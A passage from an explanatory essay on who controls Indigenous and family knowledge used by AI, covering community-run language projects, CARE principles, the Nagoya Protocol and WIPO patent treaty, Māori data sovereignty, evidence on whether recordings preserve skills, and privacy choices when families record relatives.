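A smaller language can have a simpler arrangement. *Vavanagi* (2026) describes a platform for Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers. Community members translate English sentences and record their voices, and elders review the results. The community started the project, runs it and governs the data. The elders' time probably limits how much the project can collect. An elder who checked 40 sentences an hour for five hours a week would review about 10,000 a year, and might do more for Hula by spending those hours speaking it with grandchildren.

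Some knowledge has no obvious community to ask for permission. For example, no council can speak for everyone who uses Siddha medicine. Two neighbouring peoples may also share a plant remedy, and if one publishes it, the other can no longer keep it private by refusing.

### What the rules require

The best-known principles for such decisions are CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed them in 2019, according to *IKTRACE* (2026), a paper on how academic writing represents Indigenous knowledge. Under these principles, the villages would decide who may use the practices in SEVA's files and would share in any benefit. No court enforces the principles, but some companies have accepted similar terms. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project in which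 Google doesn't own the recordings and an Indigenous committee advises on how to govern them. In 2024 Microsoft and Te Tumu Paeroa, the office of the Māori trustee, agreed to store Māori data in New Zealand under a Māori framework, according to *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024).

Binding international law addresses only part of the problem. The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, covers traditional knowledge about genetic resources, such as medicinal plants. Its member countries must take measures to ensure that anyone who obtains such knowledge from an Indigenous or local community has the community's informed consent and shares the benefits. The protocol leaves the details to national law, and the United States, where many leading AI companies are based, hasn't joined.

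A newer treaty, which WIPO's member states adopted in May 2024, covers only patents. According to WIPO's summary, anyone who seeks a patent on an invention based on a genetic resource must name the resource's country of origin. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge about the resource, the applicant must name the Indigenous people or local community that provided it. Applicants who don't know the country or community must give whatever source they have, or declare that they have none. Patent offices don't have to check this information. Applicants normally get a chance to correct an omission, and no country may cancel a patent merely because of one unless the applicant acted fraudulently.

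With AI, patent applicants could often truthfully answer "unknown" when asked where traditional knowledge came from. A drug company might ask a model for promising plants and get one that the model learned about from a healer's remedy, without finding out that a healer was involved. At a panel reported by WHO (2026), the law professor Margo Bagley said that AI could speed up drug discovery from traditional medicine but make the knowledge holders' contributions harder to trace. The treaty also wouldn't affect an assistant that told a million people about the remedy, since nobody would be applying for a patent.

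The treaty isn't in force yet. It will take effect three months after 15 parties have deposited their ratifications or accessions. By July 2026 only Malawi, Uganda, Albania and Peru had joined, according to Open AIR (2026), a research network that studies innovation in Africa. WIPO (2026) received Peru's ratification on 8 July. Liberia's Senate joined its House of Representatives in approving the treaty in November (allAfrica's *Liberia*, 2026), but the country won't count toward the 15 until its government deposits the papers. Four countries joined in 26 months, and at that pace the treaty would have 15 parties in 2032. It may go faster, because Open AIR heard unofficially that several other governments were preparing to join, though the United States firmly opposes the treaty. The treaty's rules won't apply to patent applications filed before it takes effect. Four years after it takes effect,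 its members can consider issues raised by new technologies.

UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research group, discussed a broader approach in New York on 22 September 2026. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that the proposal centred on data commons, which are shared arrangements that let a community set the conditions for using its data. A commons for SEVA's files, for example, might let any farmer read them for free, let universities use them for trials, and charge companies. The follow-up is a six-month programme of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects. None of this is binding. AIthropology Lab also questions including a technology company in discussions with the communities that should be setting the terms.

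At the WHO panel, held the same day, James Love of the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International proposed federated governance, in which each community would typically keep its own database under its own rules and outsiders would send questions to it instead of taking a copy. That would suit an assistant, which could fetch one answer with the community's permission. The community could still withdraw the record later, which is much harder once a model has trained on it.

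### Keeping data on Māori land

Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, wants Māori data to stay in Māori hands. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on her workshop at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November. Craig compared today's data and AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, the principle by which European powers claimed inhabited lands they had "discovered". Surveyors mapped Māori land before others took it, and Craig sees the same happening with data. She expects companies to take the value of Māori knowledge offshore, turn it into products and "sell it back to our own people". She also draws on Māori frameworks in which information is a living treasure that people look after rather than own.

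The comparison with land is imperfect, because a family that loses a field can't farm it, but a community still has its recordings after a company copies them. But nobody can reliably undo a copy, and restricted or sacred knowledge may lose its protection as soon as outsiders have it. Craig's argument seems strongest for that kind of knowledge and for anything a community hopes to earn money from. It seems weaker for something like a planting schedule, which in Bali worked better when more neighbours followed it.

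Craig plans to bring data about local land and water back to Papawai Marae, a Māori meeting place in the Wairarapa region, and host it there. That takes money and skilled people. Te Hiku's Papa Reo project, which aims to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own speech tools, has seven years of New Zealand government funding, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. A community without such funding may have to either store its recordings on a company's servers or make none.

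### Does a record keep knowledge alive?

Some knowledge survives recording much better than the rest. The smong story consists of words and an instruction, so a tape of it would lose little, but recordings of manual skills lose more. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser and found that none had succeeded from written sources alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who had already built one. Even physicists with published papers needed this contact, so someone learning brickmaking from a dead brickmaker's notes would probably do worse.

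Video can be enough for simple skills. Xeroulis and colleagues (2007) taught 60 medical students to stitch and tie surgical knots. A month later, students who had practised with an instructional video did about as well as those who had received expert feedback after practising, and better than those who had only practised. Students can compare their knots with the one on the screen, but hunters can't check sea ice this way against the recorded trails from Igloolik, and a hunter who misjudges the ice may fall through.

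Harder skills have needed a living teacher. In 1976, Hawaiians sailed a traditional canoe to Tahiti without instruments. They relied on Mau Piailug, a navigator from Micronesia, because nobody in Hawaii still knew how to navigate that way. Piailug later taught a Hawaiian, Nainoa Thompson, who navigated the same route in 1980.

Languages can come back from an archive if people start speaking them again. Wampanoag, a Native American language of Massachusetts, had had no fluent speakers for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird and others began to reconstruct it in the 1990s from old documents, including a Bible printed in 1663. Baird spoke it with her daughter, who grew up as its first native speaker in more than a century.

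It is harder to show that digital tools have revived anything by themselves. Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Rongo, is meant to restore the native sound of Māori, according to ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. Recording learners before and after they used it would show whether it does. In the New Zealand census, the number of people who could hold a conversation in Māori rose from about 186,000 in 2018 to about 214,000 in 2023. But Māori families and elders have run immersion preschools since 1982, so speech tools probably explain little of that rise.

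There is better evidence from farming. Gandhi and colleagues (2009) tested Digital Green, a project that filmed local farmers demonstrating techniques and had a facilitator show the films to their neighbours. In a 13-month trial in 16 Indian villages, six to seven times as many farmers took up certain techniques as with ordinary visits from agricultural advisers. The project's founders ran the trial, and they were mostly spreading recommended techniques rather than reviving old ones. Still, the trial suggests that SEVA's practices might spread further if villagers showed films of them to neighbours than if they were stored as text in a chatbot's database.

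### Recording a family

Families already have tools for recording stories. StoryWorth emails a relative one question a week for a year and prints the answers as a book. StoryCorps, an American non-profit, has recorded people interviewing each other since 2003 and, with their permission, keeps copies at the Library of Congress. The journalist James Vlahos recorded long interviews with his dying father and used the transcripts to build a chatbot, the Dadbot, which he described in Wired in 2017. These methods suit stories better than recipes, because a cook who is asked by email how much salt she uses may well not give an exact amount.

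Recording the cook at work captures more of what she knows. Someone can weigh the salt jar before and after each batch. If the amount hardly changes over five batches, she is probably careful about it. If it changes a lot, either the exact amount doesn't matter or she is adjusting to something the family should ask her about. A grandchild should then make a batch while the cook watches, because she will spot mistakes she would never have thought to warn anyone about. The family should also keep the original recording alongside any version that AI has tidied up, because the tidying may make her account as bland as the Diwali essays that people wrote with autocomplete.

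Consent is difficult within a family because one person's story can include private facts about others. A grandfather can agree to tell the story of a cousin's debts, but the cousin hasn't agreed. Even facts about one's own health can involve relatives. If a woman tells an assistant that she inherited a faulty BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, she also reveals that her sister has about an even chance of carrying it. This information is especially worth passing on because the sister could take a test. The woman should tell her sister directly and keep names out of the chat.

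Privacy law gives families limited help. European data protection rules don't apply to purely household activities, though they do bind companies that process the resulting data. The rules generally don't cover data about the dead. The main US health privacy law covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but usually not an assistant that someone consults at home.

Control therefore depends largely on the assistant's provider. OpenAI has used conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts for training unless the user opts out. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts whether it could train on their chats, and said it would keep the chats for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they didn't. Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve conversations that users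 had deleted, and the order stayed in effect until September. Family data can also pass to another company, as it did when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 and its new owner acquired the data of about 15 million customers.

Letting a company train on the chats is also a poor way to preserve a recipe, because a model will probably learn almost nothing from a single mention. The training still carries a privacy risk, though. Carlini and colleagues (2021) got an early OpenAI model to reproduce names and phone numbers word for word, including some that appeared in only one training document.

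A family can avoid most of this by keeping its recordings in its own files and transcribing them at home. Anyone can download Whisper, the OpenAI program that worried Māori leaders, and use it to transcribe a grandmother's recordings on a home computer without sending them to any company. Whisper works much better in English than in languages for which it had little training audio.
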